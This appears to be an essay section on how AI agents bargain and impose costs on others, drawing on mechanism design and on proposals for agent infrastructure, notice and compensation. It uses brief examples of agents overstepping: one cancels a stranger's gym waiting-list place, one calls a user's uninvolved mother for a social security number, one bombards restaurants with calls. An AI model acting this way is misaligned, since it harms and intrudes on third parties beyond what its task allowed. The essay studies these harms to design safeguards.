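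The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller. Each knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and either might value it more. The theorem also assumes that the two values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, and that neither person minds risk. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they make every deal that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidizes it or one of them has to take part at an expected loss. Each side has to gain enough to make honesty worthwhile, and the deal doesn't produce enough gain to do that for both.

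To see the size of the problem, treat the street as one seller. Suppose its cost, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 dollars, and so is the truck's saving, s. Both name a price at the same time. If the truck's bid is at least as high as the street's price, the truck pays the midpoint. When both sides choose their best strategies, they name

$$\text{ask}=\tfrac{2}{3}c+3,\qquad \text{bid}=\tfrac{2}{3}s+1$$

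If the street's cost is 5 dollars and the truck's saving is 7, the street asks for 6.33 and the truck bids 5.67. They make no deal, so the truck takes the detour and the 2-dollar gain is lost. These strategies produce a deal only when the saving exceeds the cost by at least 3 dollars. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no unsubsidized procedure has a higher average gain in this case. This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but captures 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are the ones with the smallest gains. Capturing the rest would take a subsidy of at least 2 dollars per negotiation, as much as the average gain from trading.

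As Krier argues, agents can make it easier to find people, exchange offers and enforce agreements. But Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost, and faster agents don't reduce it. Negotiations can also fail because the agents follow incompatible bargaining rules. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), one agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while the other walks away after two.

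The theorem has exceptions. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. A fixed price also works well. If the city sets the fee at 6 dollars and lets either side refuse, the truck that saves 7 pays it and the street with a cost of 5 accepts. Over the whole range of costs and savings, this fee captures 75% of the possible gains without haggling, but it misses some large ones, such as when the truck would save 5 dollars and the street's cost is only 1.

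*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proved that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Fixed prices can work less well for more complicated deals, because the impossibility returns with several units or types of goods, according to *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017).

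Giving agents full information about each other's costs and values doesn't reliably help them bargain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models in small markets. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, some agents knew only how the others ranked, and some knew everybody's exact costs and values. With the exact figures, sellers held out for more and total gains fell, from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a different trading task, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with the exact figures, so the effect depends on both the model and the market.

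When researchers gave a mediator all the true values and it tried to maximize the total gain, the results came close to the maximum. A mediator on a real street would have to ask the neighbors for their values, and they could exaggerate to it as easily as to the truck.

### When anyone can ask everyone

Easier communication can also make it harder to find the right person to deal with. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes what happens when AI writes job applications. A tailored letter used to take an evening to write, so it showed that the applicant wanted the job. Suppose 20 people want a job that much and the employer has time to read 40 letters, so it reads all 20. If agents make applying almost effortless and 400 people apply, each of the original 20 has a one-in-ten chance that anyone reads their letter. The employer saves no reading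 time and may miss the best candidate.

An agent can also run many negotiations at once and start them very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts bargaining over a summer rental in January of the year before. Some landlords may have an agent to reply, but a person who rents out one room and reads their own email may not.

They expect platforms to restore some cost, for example by charging people to post. They see the same reasoning, Pigou's, in charges for automated visits to websites. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) propose payments that don't require anyone to reveal a private cost. Part of each payment depends on how far a participant's activity differs from the market average. If this were applied to requests for quotes, an agent that sent 40 when the average was 15 might pay for the extra 25.

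Agents could also make many messages unnecessary. Matching algorithms can pair people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners, but everyone has to rank the options first, which is tedious for humans. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could produce these rankings from a short description. A homeowner and a painter would each submit one description, and the painter would hear only about jobs worth pricing.

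### Systems outside the agent

All of these arrangements need a way to tell whose agent did what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and license plates as well as good drivers. The paper defines agent infrastructure as shared systems outside the agent that affect how it deals with others. The table applies five of the paper's proposals to the case in which an agent canceled a gym member's place on the waiting list.

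| System | How it works | What the gym member could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links an agent's actions to a person or company | Find out who is responsible, through the gym or a court |
| Agent channel | Gives agents a separate entrance to a service | Ask the gym to block cancellations there |
| Oversight layer | Flags risky actions so that somebody can stop them | Use its records to show who approved the cancellation |
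| Incident reporting | Collects and investigates accounts of harm | Report the agent, even if it runs on a private computer |
| Rollback | Voids or reverses an action | Get the place back |

Identity binding can keep names private. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for good reason, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Leaks could still endanger whistleblowers and people hiding from someone violent.

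A separate channel for agents works only if agents use it. Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster than the web page humans use. They warn that there may be little time to do this, because agents that handle ordinary web pages well won't need a separate channel.

The oversight layer is usually for the user, who sees a flagged action and can reject it. But Chan and colleagues note that anybody who deals with an agent could run one. If the gym did, it could hold every attempt to remove somebody else until a staff member had checked it. That would protect members from a user who approves everything, provided the software didn't flag so many actions that the staff stopped reading them.

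Rollbacks give the affected person the most, so businesses may resist them. A shop can't plan its stock if customers might reverse their orders at any time. Easy reversal could also make developers and users careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest insurance under which users pay part of the cost.

Certificates of good behavior could help outsiders decide which agents to trust, but such schemes have a mixed record. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites with a certain privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

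They also discuss commitment devices, such as the escrow account in the truck example, which help agents keep agreements but possibly at the expense of people outside the agreement. For example, the residents of one street could pay a truck to use the next street, where nobody has an agent.

### The price of a question

Giving every affected person a say means asking each of them. Bhatt argues in the *Noema* essay *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that each question takes people's time and attention and sometimes intrudes on their privacy. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients.

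Agents' requests fall most heavily on the people who answer fastest. In one of Bhatt's examples, an agent needs its user's social security number for a credit card application, but the user is in a meeting. The agent calls the user's mother, who never agreed to be involved, because she knows the number and usually picks up.

Bhatt wants agents to log whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer. People should also be told when somebody's agent has built a profile of them, and be able to correct it or opt out. Each agent could have a limit on questions per hour, but if 15 agents may each ask a nurse two questions an hour, she could still get 30. A limit on the questions each person receives would protect her better, but the agents would then need a shared record of who had asked her what.

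### Moving a meeting of eight

Suppose an office manager's agent is about to move a meeting of eight people. Asking them first would take a dollar's worth of each person's time, or 8 dollars in all. If there is a 10% chance that the move would cost somebody 200 dollars, perhaps for a train ticket, the expected loss is 20 dollars, so asking is worthwhile. If the chance is below 4%, the expected loss is less than 8 dollars, and asking costs more than it saves.

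The agent could instead move the meeting, tell everyone, and move it back if anyone objects. Suppose reading the notice costs each person 10 cents and moving the meeting back is free, but an objection may come too late to prevent the loss. These are the expected costs to the eight people, in dollars.

| What the agent does | 10% chance of a 200-dollar loss | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the meeting without telling anyone in time | 20.00 | 4.00 |
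| Asks all eight first | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Gives notice, and half of objections come in time | 10.80 | 2.80 |
| Gives notice, and nine in ten come in time | 2.80 | 1.20 |

At 2%, notice is better than asking in both versions. At 10%, which is better depends on whether people read their messages in time. A notice sent on Monday about a Friday meeting may work as well as asking, but one sent at midnight about an 8 a.m. meeting is nearly useless.

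The agent also needs to know how to handle an objection. Suppose moving the meeting would save the company 100 dollars in room hire, and the only person it inconveniences would lose 5. If that person vetoes the move, the two sides together are 95 dollars worse off than if it had gone ahead. If the company only has to compensate them, it pays 5, moves the meeting and is 95 ahead. If the person would lose 200 instead, the company won't pay that much to save 100, so the meeting stays where it is.

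The company could pay a person with a veto to agree, but if all eight people have one, any of them can hold out for too much. If the company instead compensates people for the losses they report, a person who loses 5 dollars can claim 50. A fixed payment of 5 dollars would stop that, but it would be far too little for somebody with a nonrefundable ticket. The office could combine a small fixed payment, or more likely a free lunch, with a right to refuse for a serious reason, so that nobody has to put a price on something like a hospital appointment.

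### Which form of say suits whom

The eight could also agree in advance that meetings may move within the same day if everyone gets a day's notice. Their agents could then handle most changes without asking anyone. The table compares a standing rule like this with four other ways to protect people.

| Form of say | Whom it protects well | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | People who are easy to reach and could lose a lot, such as a guest with a hotel room | Too many agents ask, or one refusal blocks everybody |
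| Standing rules | Groups, and people nobody can name beforehand, such as future gym members | The case is unusual, or the rule-maker has other interests |
| Deposits | People with many small, similar costs, such as painters | The user can't afford one, or the recipient keeps it unfairly |
| Notice with reversal | People who read messages and are unlikely to lose much | The harm is immediate, or reversal hurts somebody else |
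| Later challenge | People with a large loss they can prove | They never find out, or the claim isn't worth the trouble |

A painter could ask for a 3-dollar deposit with each request and return it only if the customer hires them. This would discourage the hundredth request about as well as a charge would. But a painter could advertise for requests just to keep the deposits, so a trade association or website might have to hold the money.

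Reversal needs more care with a hotel booking than it did with the meeting. If an agent cancels a stranger's room and the hotel gives it to a third guest, returning the room to the stranger means evicting that guest, who did nothing wrong. Getting the stranger's consent in advance is better here, since the agent has only one person to ask and the user can go elsewhere if the stranger refuses.

Challenging an agent's action afterwards is the weakest protection for small losses, and, judging by Shi and DiFranzo's review, few agents offer a clear way to do it. It would work better if the affected person didn't have to start the process. The gym could review a sample of its agents' cancellations every month, restore any places they had taken wrongly and charge the users responsible. Those members would get their places back without having to notice the loss, prove it or hire a lawyer.
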